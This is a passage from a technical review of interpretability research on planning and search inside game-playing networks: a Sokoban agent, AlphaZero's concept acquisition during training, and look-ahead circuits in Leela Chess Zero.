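Researchers could settle the order with the existing checkpoints by measuring *a* and *b* separately, though they would need to identify the path channels afresh at each checkpoint. They could also test it behaviourally by removing all the targets from a board and measuring how far routes grow from the boxes, then restoring the targets, removing the boxes and measuring how far routes grow from the targets.

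### Whether this is search

Bush and colleagues conclude that their trained agent applies a learned search procedure to an implicit model of Sokoban. They cite as evidence that the agent extends routes from several boxes and targets at once and drops routes that would not work. They also argue that searching from both ends suits Sokoban because boxes and targets are obvious places to start. One of the strongest Sokoban programs without deep learning also searches forward and backward.

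This evidence is limited because the probes assign a single label to each square, so a decoded map can show only one direction per square. A network that held one plan and repeatedly repaired it with heuristics could produce the same series of maps.

This possibility is why Taufeeque and colleagues doubted in 2024 that the network searches. They had found no sign that it represents several plans at once or compares their values. They trained probes to predict the value head's estimate from single squares, which explained 41% to 79% of its variance, depending on the layer. On inspection, however, the probes' outputs did not seem to match the values of different plans. The number of thinking steps a level needed was also only weakly related to the number of positions A* examined.

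The path channels resolve much of this. They represent each direction separately, so two routes can be active from the same square, and the winner-takes-all connections select one. The weak relation to A* is also weaker evidence than it seems. A* examines positions one after another, so its running time depends on how many there are. The DRC extends all its routes in parallel, so its thinking time should depend more on their length, and the levels that needed more thinking time did tend to have longer solutions.

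*Pacing Outside the Box* had already called this network a mesa-optimizer in 2024, before anyone had identified the mechanism. Taufeeque and colleagues made the same claim in 2025 with the mechanism in hand. They list four components of a search algorithm and argue that parts of the network correspond to each one:

| Component | Closest match in the network |
|---|---|
| Representation of states | Squares in the path channels |
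| Transition model | Extension kernels and stopping signals |
| Rule for what to explore next | Preference for going straight over turning |
| Value function for choosing a plan | Strength of the path activations |

The last match, which the researchers draw between the path activations and a Q function, is the most contentious. A Q function estimates how much reward an action will lead to. In the network, targets produce positive values and obstacles produce negative ones, and both spread along routes until the network settles on the strongest direction. Yet the activations don't reflect the penalty for each step. In the experiment with two partly built routes, the network chose the longer one when both needed two more squares. Its built-in preference for "down" over "right" is also unrelated to reward. A critic could argue that the network measures how well a route has connected rather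 than how good the result would be.

However, a network that ignores path length could still be searching. Breadth-first search finds a shortest path without comparing the lengths of finished paths. It extends all paths at the same rate and stops when the first one reaches the goal. The DRC usually prefers short routes for much the same reason.

A stronger objection is that the known mechanism compares routes for one box, while much of Sokoban's difficulty comes from boxes getting in each other's way. Nobody has found a part of the network that compares complete solutions, such as different orders for moving the boxes. The agent that endlessly swaps two boxes on the same target appears not to make such a comparison, at least in that level.

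FAR.AI, the organization behind this Sokoban network, had earlier studied a simpler network that solves mazes. *A Recurrent CNN Finds Maze Paths by Filling Dead Ends* describes how that network marks dead ends as negative and works inward until only the path between two points remains. The post calls the network "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but considers its range of goals too limited for studying more capable mesa-optimizers. The Sokoban network handles a harder problem, with irreversible moves and several boxes, but its known circuit also has the narrow goal of connecting boxes to targets.

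There is a good case that the network searches when it plans a route for a single box, even under the strict 2024 definition of search, which allows partial plans. The network generates several routes, weakens those that run into obstacles and selects the strongest. Search over the whole level remains unproven, and the label "mesa-optimizer" is best supported when it refers only to routing a single box.

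When planning could have begun also depends on how planning is defined. Revising a single route requires extension kernels and negative values at obstacles, and nobody has established when either formed. Choosing between rival routes through the known mechanism also requires the winner-takes-all connections, so this kind of search probably did not begin until the network had trained for at least 10 million steps.

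## When AlphaZero acquires human chess concepts

The Sokoban probes predict an agent's own future moves, so their labels change as the agent learns. Probes for chess concepts can use fixed labels. For example, whether a player is in check depends only on the board, so researchers can test every checkpoint on the same labeled positions.

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues tracked when human chess concepts appeared over a million steps of AlphaZero's training. The 2021 preprint and the revised 2022 journal version differ on when some concepts appeared. Most of the concepts they tested describe the current position, and only the few that depend on possible future moves are relevant to look-ahead.

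### Reading a concept from the network

A concept in this study is any function that turns a chess position into a number. The researchers took 93 of them from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a chess engine that scores positions with hand-written rules. One function scores mobility, which depends on how many squares a side's pieces attack. Others score king safety, threats or the position as a whole. The researchers wrote another 116, including one that checks whether a side has both its bishops and another that checks whether it can capture the opposing queen.

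AlphaZero's network has 20 main layers, each with 16,384 activations. For every concept, layer and checkpoint, the researchers trained a new linear probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games. If *z* is a layer's activations and *c* the value of the concept, the probe's weights *w* and constant *b* minimize

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(w\cdot z_n + b - c_n\right)^2 + \lambda\left(\lVert w\rVert_1 + |b|\right)$$

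The second term penalizes large weights and pushes most weights to zero, so the probe uses only a small part of the layer. For yes-or-no concepts, the probe's output first passes through a function that maps it to a value between 0 and 1.

The researchers scored numerical concepts by *r*², the share of the concept's variation across unseen positions that the probe predicts. For yes-or-no concepts, they used equal numbers of positive and negative examples and rescaled the accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1. On this scale, 90% accuracy becomes 0.8.

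*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* presents the scores for each concept in a what-when-where plot, a grid with training steps along one axis and layers along the other. The plot shows when a concept becomes readable at a given layer and where the network computes it at a given checkpoint. Layer 0 is the raw board and step 0 is the untrained network, so these two edges of the grid serve as baselines. Each side's piece count is readable everywhere on the grid, including both edges, so its readability does not come from training. The difference between the two sides' material becomes readable only with training.

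### The timeline

The table combines dates from both versions of the paper. It lists separately what probes can detect, what influences the network's value estimate (its estimate of who will win), and which moves the network prefers.

| Training steps | Evidence | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Value estimate | Material and space first have a measurable influence |
| After 8,000 | Value estimate | King safety, threats and mobility first have a measurable influence |
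| 10,000–30,000 | Value estimate | The network learns most of the importance of material |
| After 16,000 | Probes | Stockfish's total score starts to become much more readable |
| 25,000–60,000 | Preferred moves | Standard openings replace a nearly uniform choice |
| About 32,000 | Probes | Many concepts begin a rapid rise |
| 32,000 onward | Value estimate | The influence of king safety, threats and mobility grows substantially |
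| 128,000 | Probes and value estimate | Stockfish's total score levels off, and piece values approach the usual ones |

To measure influence on the value estimate, McGrath and colleagues predicted it directly from the concepts:

$$\hat v = \tanh(w\cdot c + b)$$

Here *c* is a list of concept values, and *w* measures how strongly each one is associated with a better estimate. When *c* contained only the differences in the numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, the weights gave the relative worth of each piece. After 128,000 training steps, these were close to the values that chess teachers use, in which a rook is worth five pawns and a queen nine.

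The preprint dates the influence of material to 16,000 steps and says the influence of space appears late. In the journal version, both appear at 2,000 steps. The later analysis covers three training runs and reports when a weight first differs from zero with statistical confidence, so it can detect an influence too small to matter much in play. In both versions, king safety, threats and mobility become important around 32,000 steps, about 3% of the run.

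Most of the dates are successive doublings, such as 16,000, 32,000 and 64,000 steps, which suggests that the researchers compared checkpoints spaced roughly that way. If so, a date of 32,000 could be wrong by many thousands of steps. The dates also depend on the training setup. McGrath and colleagues point out that the openings would appear earlier or later if the network generating the practice games were updated more or less often. They also cut the learning rate to a tenth of its initial value at 100,000 steps, which might explain part of the levelling off at 128,000.

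### Fast, slow and declining concepts

The network's preference for 1. e4, which moves the king's pawn two squares, developed fastest, within about 10,000 steps, or 1% of training. Stockfish's total score was barely readable from the network's activations before 16,000 steps. Its *r*² in the middle layers exceeded 0.75 by 64,000 steps and stopped improving at about 128,000. The network then continued to refine its openings for hundreds of thousands of steps.

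In well-trained networks, Stockfish's scores for threats, material and imbalance (which rewards certain combinations of pieces, such as two bishops) are easiest to read in an early layer and much harder in later ones. The network may use these scores for an intermediate calculation and then discard them, or it may store them in a form that a linear probe misses. Imbalance has almost no influence on the final value estimate, which fits the first explanation.

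The other kind of decline happens over training. After about 100,000 steps, Stockfish's material score becomes harder to read from the later layers. Its threat score matches the network's activations increasingly well at first, then less well as AlphaZero gets stronger. The network may still contain information about material and threats. Stockfish's material score includes adjustments for the particular position, and a stronger network may weigh pieces differently. The plain difference in piece counts, which has no such adjustments, becomes easier to read toward the later layers.

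A few concepts never become readable, and many of these involve pawns. This may be because the probe can use only a few activations. There are usually more pawns than other pieces, spread over many squares, so the probe will miss much of the information about them.

### Openings in AlphaZero and in human history

The untrained network gives all 20 legal first moves about the same probability, and this remains roughly true until 25,000 training steps. The probabilities of 1. e4 and 1. d4, the two most popular human first moves, then rise quickly. By 60,000 steps, the network gives four standard replies to 1. e4 a combined probability of 80%, up from 20% at the start. After 1. e4 e5, it favours advancing the queen's pawn for a short part of training, then settles on developing a knight.

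McGrath and colleagues compared this history with recorded human games going back to the fifteenth century. They measured the variety of first moves by entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here *p* is the probability of each move, and 2^*H* is the number of equally likely moves that would produce the same variety.

| Source of first moves | Entropy in bits | Equivalent number of moves |
|---|---|---|
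| Untrained AlphaZero network | 4.32 | 20 |
| After a million steps, average of several runs | 2.86 | 7.3 |
| Human games, 1400–1800 | 0.33 | 1.3 |
| Top human games, end of the twentieth century | 1.87 | 3.7 |

AlphaZero narrowed its choice of first move during training, while human players widened theirs over time from an almost universal 1. e4. This contrast is partly due to how each history begins. AlphaZero started with every move equally likely, so it could only become more selective. Its training games also include deliberate randomness to encourage exploration, which keeps some probability on poor moves. The human record has only 135 games from before 1800 and comes mostly from fairly skilled players, whereas AlphaZero's history includes its beginner stage.

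Different training runs can also settle on different openings. In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black has two main replies that experts now consider about equally good. Two of four AlphaZero runs gave 93% and 89% of their probability to the Berlin Defence, while the other two gave 89% and 86% to the older reply, 3...a6. Human players long thought the Berlin slightly inferior, and it became fashionable only after Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, used it at the top level. In the run the researchers examined most closely, the network adopted the Berlin after about 100,000 training steps.

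### A grandmaster's view of the checkpoints

Kramnik, a co-author of the paper, studied games between checkpoints before seeing the other results and described how their play differed. Each pair of checkpoints played 100 games, and the later checkpoint won all 100 games in the first pairing.

| Checkpoints | Kramnik's assessment |
|---|---|
| 16,000 and 32,000 steps | The earlier one misjudges material in complex positions and loses pieces in bad exchanges |
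| 32,000 and 64,000 steps | The later one judges king safety better, and the earlier one overrates its own attacks |
| 64,000 and 128,000 steps | The later one can better tell which attacks will work, so it accepts sacrifices and then defends successfully |

The 64,000-step version won 79 games against its predecessor, drew 20 and lost one. For the last match, the paper's journal version gives 52 wins, 20 draws and 8 losses for the 128,000-step version. These add up to only 80 games, so at least one figure must be wrong.

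Kramnik's account matches the probes and value weights well, in that AlphaZero learns about material first and king safety later. He also thought that AlphaZero learned tactics, such as short sequences that win a piece, before long-term positional play. To test this, he chose ten tactical openings and ten quiet ones, and the researchers had each pair of checkpoints play 1,000 games from each set. Between 32,000 and 64,000 steps, AlphaZero gained 365 rating points in the tactical openings and 343 in the quiet ones. Between 64,000 and 128,000 steps, it gained 152 in the tactical openings and 123 in the quiet ones.

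The differences are small, and the researchers call them circumstantial evidence. Quiet openings also produce more draws (58% against 34% in the later match), which can shrink a rating gap even if the stronger player has improved just as much. Their explanation for a delay is that the network spreads its probability over many moves early in training, so the tree search examines more alternatives and cannot look as far ahead. As the network learns to dismiss bad moves, the same amount of search reaches deeper. If this is right, AlphaZero's play can become more far-sighted without the network itself learning to look further ahead.

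### Which concepts involve future moves

To see what the timeline implies about look-ahead, it helps to sort the concepts by what a program would need to calculate them:

| What the calculation needs | Examples |
|---|---|
| Where the pieces stand | Material, two bishops, doubled or isolated pawns |
| Which squares the pieces attack now | Check, pins, forks, mobility, much of king safety and Stockfish's threat score |
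| A possible next move | Capturing the queen, giving check, threatening mate |
| The next move in the recorded game | Whether a capture happens on a given square |

The first two groups are static. Even Stockfish's threat score is computed from a single position, because the engine calculates continuations separately, in its search. The third group is the most relevant to look-ahead, but it can also be partly static. For example, a program can usually tell that a queen can be captured by checking whether an enemy piece attacks its square.

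The mate concept is more demanding. It is true when the opponent could checkmate the player in one move if it were the opponent's turn. To verify this by calculation, a program must search the opponent's moves for a check that no reply escapes. None of the concepts requires finding a forced mate over several moves, so even perfect scores would be weak evidence of longer plans.

The mate concept becomes more readable through successive layers of the trained network. McGrath and colleagues initially concluded that the network had learned to look ahead by at least one move. The journal version is more cautious and describes some one-step planning as "arguably encoded". The paper describes where in the network mate threats become readable but doesn't separately report when this happens during training.

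The probe's mistakes provide a second piece of evidence. The researchers examined the positions where, at the end of training, a probe for Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In all 12 of those where the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring rules can ignore a half-finished exchange because its search will play the exchange out. AlphaZero's search can stop partway through one, so it is more useful for its network to predict the result. This example was the first combination of concept, layer and checkpoint the researchers tried, not one selected from many.

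Pattern recognition could explain both findings. The network could learn which arrangements around a king usually lead to mate, and that an attacked queen is a disadvantage, without representing the moves that follow. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that a probe may detect something that merely accompanies a concept. Separating a concept from what accompanies it is especially hard in chess, where concepts constrain each other. If a queen is shielding its king from attack, for example, a researcher cannot move the queen out of danger without also putting the king in check.

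The results therefore don't establish look-ahead, but they suggest that the network had some of the prerequisites for it early in training. Threats gained influence over the value estimate after material did. A network that tracks which captures and checks are available has some of the information it needs to follow a line of play.

### Replications on open networks

DeepMind did not release AlphaZero's network, so other researchers cannot repeat the original analysis. In *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, Hammersborg and Strümke (2023) instead used Leela Chess Zero, whose developers publish checkpoints. They chose a family of Leela networks with almost the same architecture as AlphaZero's and probed 12 checkpoints for eight concepts, with random labels as a control. The plots closely resembled the originals. This supports the general pattern but not its timing,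 because the number of games between Leela checkpoints varies and the checkpoints cannot be matched directly to AlphaZero's training steps. McGrath and colleagues had also found very similar plots in a second AlphaZero run.

Hammersborg and Strümke (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, trained small AlphaZero-style agents on reduced boards. On a board of 4 by 5 squares, material advantage was the first concept to become detectable in the network. The ability to capture the opposing queen followed at around 30 training iterations, and mate threats at around 50, with 250 games per iteration. The researchers explain this order by the fact that when both sides move almost at random, the side with more pieces controls more squares and is more likely to deliver checkmate by chance. Material therefore predicts the winner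 before the agent has any skill.

This order is less clear in a larger agent on a 6-by-6 board. Probes could already detect material advantage and mate threats before training, probably because the larger network carried enough information about the board through its layers. A high probe score for mate threats therefore does not by itself show that a network has learned to anticipate anything. It has to be compared with the score at step 0, which the what-when-where plots make possible.

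The smaller agent also raises doubts about human concepts as a vocabulary. It learned to play its version of chess optimally, yet probes could read only weakly whether it was in check. Something so basic to human players seems to have been unnecessary, at least in a form that a linear probe can find. (*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) applies similar probes to AlphaZero in the board game Hex.)

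### Looking for concepts without human names

In the full AlphaZero network, most human concepts stop becoming easier to read from the activations about halfway through the layers. McGrath and colleagues infer that their list of concepts mainly covers the earlier part of the computation. They also broke the activations down into recurring patterns without using human labels. They could interpret some of the early patterns, such as a map of where pieces can move diagonally, but could not explain most of the later ones.

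Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find concepts that human players lack. They first selected difficult positions by taking two versions of AlphaZero from its training history, 75 rating points apart, and keeping the positions where the two chose different moves. By the standard formula, a 75-point lead means scoring about 61% against the weaker player, though the 2023 preprint gives 68%. Disagreement between two such strong versions suggests that the better move depends on something AlphaZero learned late.

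For each position, the researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero's tree search preferred with lines that it rejected. They looked for a sparse vector *v* that matched the network's activations better along the preferred line at every step *t*:

$$v\cdot z_t^{\text{preferred}} \geq v\cdot z_t^{\text{rejected}}$$

If the preferred line instead avoids something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed. Many of these vectors are useless or describe familiar ideas, so the researchers applied two filters.

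The researchers first tested whether another network could learn each concept. The student was the latest checkpoint that agreed with the final network on the best move in fewer than 20% of the concept's example positions. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, one student, a checkpoint from step 16,000, improved as much as it would have in 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. It learned less from randomly chosen AlphaZero positions.

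The second filter kept concepts that activation patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct better than patterns from human games could. It removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

Four leading grandmasters, Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, then tried to learn some of these concepts. They attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

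| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, did equally well on 3 and did worse on 2. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreats the bishop to the square where the grandmaster would have put it immediately. The pawn move weakens the black king just enough that White can give up its queen several moves later and still come out ahead.

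Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. It had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's lines, so the grandmasters may just have learned to look for stranger moves. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. But given how many concepts improved and how many got worse, the standard error calculated the usual way across 13 concepts would be at least about 0.3, so the result is less certain than it appears.

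These concepts concern sequences of moves, but they may not be better evidence of planning than piece values or king safety. The tree search produces the sequences, and the researchers then give the network each position in a sequence and record its activations. A concept vector may therefore only describe what makes each of those positions good. To show that the network looks ahead, the researchers would have to find the later moves represented in its activations for the starting position, before any search.

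Researchers also tested whether the network uses some of these concepts. They used vectors for known strategic themes to shift the final network's activations toward a theme, and the network then solved more puzzles of that kind. This goes further than the original probes, but a network can favour moves that fit a theme without working out what happens next, and the test did not include earlier checkpoints. AlphaZero's training history therefore shows when the network learned many of the concepts behind good chess, but not when it began to look ahead, if it did.

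## Look-ahead inside Leela Chess Zero

The best evidence that a chess network looks ahead comes from Leela, not AlphaZero. In 2024, Jenner and colleagues found that Leela's policy network represents future moves, and other studies have since extended and qualified their result. All of these studies examine fully trained networks.

### The network and the puzzles

The researchers ran the policy network, a 15-layer transformer with about 109 million parameters, without MCTS. The network keeps 768 activations for each square. Each layer has 24 attention heads, components that copy information from some squares to others. At the end, the network scores each legal move using only the activations for the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. The researchers guessed that it might also store future moves at the squares those moves involve.

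Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move. They used puzzles whose solutions have at least three moves, counting the player's current move, the opponent's reply and the player's follow-up. A strong network could solve many of these puzzles by recognizing a familiar pattern. In a post about the research, Jenner recalls that early results on such puzzles were noisy and the effects often small.

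The researchers therefore used a much weaker Leela network, with 390,000 parameters, to filter out puzzles where it gave any of the player's moves a probability above 10%. To make the continuation predictable, they also required the full network to give each of the player's moves a probability of at least 50%, and the weak network to give the opponent's reply at least 50%. (Two later studies that reuse these criteria give the weak network's limits as 5% and 70%.) About 22,500 puzzles remained.

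Filtering makes sacrifices more common. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, the opponent's reply captures the piece the player just moved, compared with 47% before filtering. The results therefore apply to hard tactical positions that Leela gets right, which are a small part of chess.

### Patching one square at a time

The position below simplifies the puzzle that Jenner and colleagues use as their main example. Capital letters are White's pieces, lowercase letters are Black's, and N is a knight.

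```
   a b c d e f g h
8  . . q . . r . k
7  . . . . . . p p
6  . . . . . . . .
5  . . . . N . . .
4  . . B R . . . .
3  . . . . . . . .
2  . . . . . P P P
1  . . . . . . K .
```

White moves the knight to g6, giving check. Black's only legal reply is to capture the knight with the pawn on h7, which opens the file in front of the king. White's rook then moves from d4 to h4 with checkmate. The knight sacrifice works only because of the rook move, so a network that looks ahead should use information about h4 when it chooses to move the knight to g6.

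Activation patching tests this. A program makes small changes to the board, such as adding a pawn or moving a piece, and keeps those that cut Leela's probability for the correct move below 10% but barely affect the weak network. In the researchers' example, the changed square is h6, where a black pawn would block the rook's check in the simplified position. The researchers then patch activations from Leela's run on the changed board into its run on the original, one square and one layer at a time.

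They measure the damage as a fall in the log odds of the correct move, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is its probability. In the example, the most important square changes from layer to layer:

| Layers | Most important square | Role in the puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Early | h6 | The only square that differs between the boards |
| Middle | h4 | Where the rook lands on the follow-up |
| Late | g6 | Where the knight lands on the current move |

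The effects at h6 and g6 were expected, because the boards differ at h6 and the network computes the knight move's score partly from g6, but neither reason applies to h4. Across all the puzzles, patching the follow-up's landing square at layer 10 lowered the log odds by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability from 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the remaining squares in each puzzle lowered them by an average of only 0.55.

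The landing square of the opponent's reply had no similar effect of its own. The researchers suggest this may be because the reply is usually obvious, or because hiding the opponent's best defence does not make the player's move look worse.

### Heads that connect the two moves

If information at h4 affects the choice of g6, some part of the network must move it from h4 to g6. The researchers patched the output of each attention head separately, and patching L12H12 had a far larger effect than patching any other head. Each head has 4,096 attention entries, one for each ordered pair of squares, which set how strongly one square draws information from another. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest entry in L12H12 was the one that moves information from the follow-up move's landing square to the current move's landing square.

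Setting that single entry to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A drop of 1.5 would reduce a 50% probability to 18%. In most puzzles the drop was smaller, so the network must often use other routes or rely less on the follow-up. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 entries together had a much smaller effect than zeroing the single entry, except when the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the player's move. In those puzzles, the other entries together had the larger effect.

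Other heads seem to compute the consequences of the follow-up move. The researchers found 78 heads whose attention patterns resemble the legal moves of a particular piece: 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. They predicted that if the follow-up was a rook move, the rook heads would use the rook's landing square to compute what it could attack from there.

To test this, they stopped the matching heads from reading that square, except for the connection to the square the piece would come from. They used only puzzles that continue beyond the follow-up, so that the follow-up had later consequences. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Doing the same to heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

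### Predicting the follow-up with a probe

The researchers also trained a probe to identify the follow-up. Given the landing square *x* of the current move, it computes a probability for every square *y*:

$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\left(h_y^\top U^\top V h_x\right)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\left(h_{y'}^\top U^\top V h_x\right)}$$

Here *h* is a square's column of activations, and *U* and *V* are the probe's learned matrices. The formula has the same form as the one that determines which squares L12H12 reads from. A second probe then predicts where the piece will come from.

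On puzzles left out of its training, the probe predicted the follow-up move's landing square with 92% accuracy after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights. This baseline is important because the landing-square probe has about 49,000 weights, compared with 160 in each Sokoban probe for single squares.

The baseline shows that the probe does not solve the puzzles by itself. But a trained network also represents attacks, pins and weak squares, and those alone might be enough to predict the follow-up. Probing the weak network that failed the puzzles would be a more demanding comparison. If its activations predicted the follow-up almost as well, the probe's 92% accuracy would be poor evidence of look-ahead, though the patching results would still be hard to explain without look-ahead.

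### Longer lines and alternative moves

Cruz extended the tests to moves 5 and 7, the player's next two moves after the follow-up. Patching the landing square of move 5 had a noticeable effect in most types of puzzle. The effect was small for move 7, and a probe predicted that move only slightly better than a probe on a network with random weights. Seven moves is therefore close to the limit of what these methods can detect, and Leela does not reliably look that far ahead.

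The results depended heavily on where the pieces land:

| Landing squares of three consecutive moves | Typical case | Effect of patching the last one |
|---|---|---|
| The first two match and the last differs | A sacrifice, as in the example | Strong |
| All three differ | An unrelated reply | Moderate |
| The last two match | A recapture | Weak |

The same order held whether the last of the three was move 3 or move 5, and partly held for move 7. L12H12 also carried information back from moves 5 and 7 in some types of puzzle. This suggests the network reuses part of its mechanism when looking different numbers of moves ahead. But L12H12 mattered more in puzzles that end in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, mattered more in the rest.

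Cruz also looked for puzzles in which Leela had two leading candidate moves, each with a clear continuation. Only about 600 of 4 million puzzles qualified. Patching the square of one line's follow-up often raised the probability of the other line's first move, and Cruz concludes that the network considers several lines. However, the probabilities of all moves add up to 100%, so lowering one candidate's probability automatically raises the others. The result suggests that each candidate depends on its own follow-up, but it does not show that the network compares the two lines before its output layer.

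*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides related evidence from BT4, a newer Leela network. Lin and colleagues broke the network's computation into thousands of simpler components, called features, and found the 100 that most affected each of its two preferred moves. On average, the two sets overlapped by only 7%, so the network seems to assess candidate moves largely in parallel. Part of this separation probably comes from the network's design, which scores each move from the squares where it starts and ends. Lin and colleagues also found look-ahead in one of their example positions.

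### Correct moves that the final layers override

A network can also look ahead successfully and still play the wrong move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the same Leela network as Jenner and colleagues, though they put its size at about 95 million parameters. They turned off everything after a chosen layer and passed the remaining activations to the output head, which gave them the move the network would play if it stopped there. They then held a tournament between these shortened networks, with layers numbered from 0 to 14:

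| Last layer in use | Rating in the tournament |
|---|---|
| None (encoded board only) | 351 |
| 5 | 993 |
| 10 | 1082 |
| 12 | 1356 |
| 13 | 1670 |
| 14 (full network) | 2268 |

In many puzzles, the winning move was the top choice at some middle or late layer but not in the final output. The researchers call these forgotten puzzles. Using almost the same filters as the 2024 study, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68% the network plays a quiet move instead.

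Some of these early solutions must be lucky, because the method gives the network 15 chances to pick the right move before its final output, and the early and middle layers favour aggressive moves, which are often correct in these puzzles. The researchers therefore repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. Patching the square of the follow-up move again had an unusually large effect, and probes predicted the follow-up move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

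Sandmann and colleagues also tested whether the early solutions depended on look-ahead. They used the forgotten puzzles in which patching had shown look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first at layer 13. Zeroing the crucial entry in L12H12 displaced that move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 5.8% when they zeroed the head's strongest other entry. They consider 29.9% a lower bound because the information can take other routes. Even so, heuristics could have produced some of the remaining solutions.

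The researchers attribute the override to a learned preference for safe play. Later layers give more weight to the player's own king safety and to reducing the opponent's threats. When they shifted the activations at layer 13 to make the network give those threats less weight, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led it to solve 519 more and fail 129 it had previously solved.

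This supports their explanation, but besides restoring lost solutions, the changed network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before. Pushing the network toward sharper moves helps with puzzles in general because many of their solutions are sacrifices, so 71.7% is probably an overestimate of the share of failures caused by an override alone.

Leela learns to predict which moves a tree search will visit. When the researchers ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93% of its visits went to the correct move, so the training target does not explain the forgetting. Positions like these are probably rare in training, where cautious moves are usually better.

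The network's value head, which estimates the player's chances of winning, also gives low estimates in forgotten puzzles, averaging 21.6% compared with 63.0% in solved ones. The estimate rises to 75.6% once the correct move is played. Sandmann and colleagues attribute the low initial estimate to the value head's training, in which it learns to predict the results of games guided by the network's own preferences. If the network is unlikely to play the winning move, a low estimate is accurate.

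Lin and colleagues describe a similar failure in BT4. In one position, the network assigned a probability of 28.8% to a queen move that gives immediate checkmate and 35.8% to a pawn capture. Suppressing a feature that detects one of the player's own defensive pawns raised the probability of the checkmating move to 90.6%. They attribute the failure to the network weighting defence too heavily.

These findings make it harder to infer planning from behaviour, because neither a correct move nor a wrong one shows whether the network looked ahead. The same problem would affect a study of training. If a network began to look ahead while its later layers still favoured safe moves, its solve rate on sacrifice puzzles might stay flat. The rate might then jump when that preference weakened, even if look-ahead had not improved. Researchers who relied on solve rates would date the start of look-ahead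 too late.

### A general procedure or many patterns

A reader commenting on Jenner's post offers a sceptical explanation of how Leela solves the knight-sacrifice puzzle. The network may have learned that a knight move to g6 is often good when the enemy king is on h8, another piece covers g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. At first it would choose the move too often, but it could learn the exceptions with more training. On this view, Leela recognizes patterns that span several moves without working through the moves themselves.

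Pattern matching could explain much of the evidence. The rook's landing square would be part of the pattern, so patching it would disrupt the match. An attention head would have to move that part of the pattern to g6, and a probe could decode it. Cruz accepts that the experiments cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

A general procedure would predict a move, work out the resulting position and assess it, so it should handle combinations absent from training. A collection of patterns would need training examples of each kind of combination. The weak-network filter rules out simple patterns, but the full network has about 280 times as many parameters and could store far more complicated ones.

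The piece movement heads are better evidence for a general mechanism. They seem to apply the way a rook moves to a square where no rook stands yet, which is part of working through a move. The network also reuses L12H12 at different distances, which suggests something broader than a list of memorized tactics. But a fully general procedure should not depend so much on whether the opponent recaptures on the same square or whether the line ends in checkmate.

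A different network's performance in unfamiliar positions gives the sceptics some support. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) examines a transformer with 270 million parameters that also plays without search. Its rating is 2750 in ordinary chess but falls toward amateur level in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting squares. A network that relied mostly on a general procedure should lose less strength. But looking ahead also requires judging the positions reached, and that judgement could fail in unfamiliar positions even if the look-ahead still worked.

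Leela meets the definition of look-ahead in many of the selected puzzles. It is still unclear how general the mechanism is and how much it contributes to the network's overall strength. Researchers could investigate this with a controlled experiment in which they train a network on games with one kind of combination removed, then test whether it finds that combination and whether the same heads are involved.

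Jenner does not claim that the network searches, but strongly suspects that it sometimes compares lines of play. Jenner also doubts that it contains a general-purpose search that could be used to pursue a different goal, the kind that most concerns researchers who worry about learned optimization.

### When look-ahead appeared

No published study appears to have repeated these tests on networks from different points in Leela's training, so it is unknown when look-ahead emerged. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in six Leela networks of various sizes and training generations, but they tested for look-ahead in only one. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) follows another chess transformer through training. That network learned to move its own pieces, then to produce a legal move, and later to identify all the legal moves. The study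 does not track representations of future moves.

The order of the layers may not match the order in which the network learned during training, though the two can look alike. In one puzzle that Sandmann and colleagues trace, the early layers favor greedy captures, later layers favor checks, and the full network finds the knight sacrifice. This resembles a beginner's progress, and the late layers' emphasis on king safety resembles AlphaZero's training, in which material became important before king safety did.

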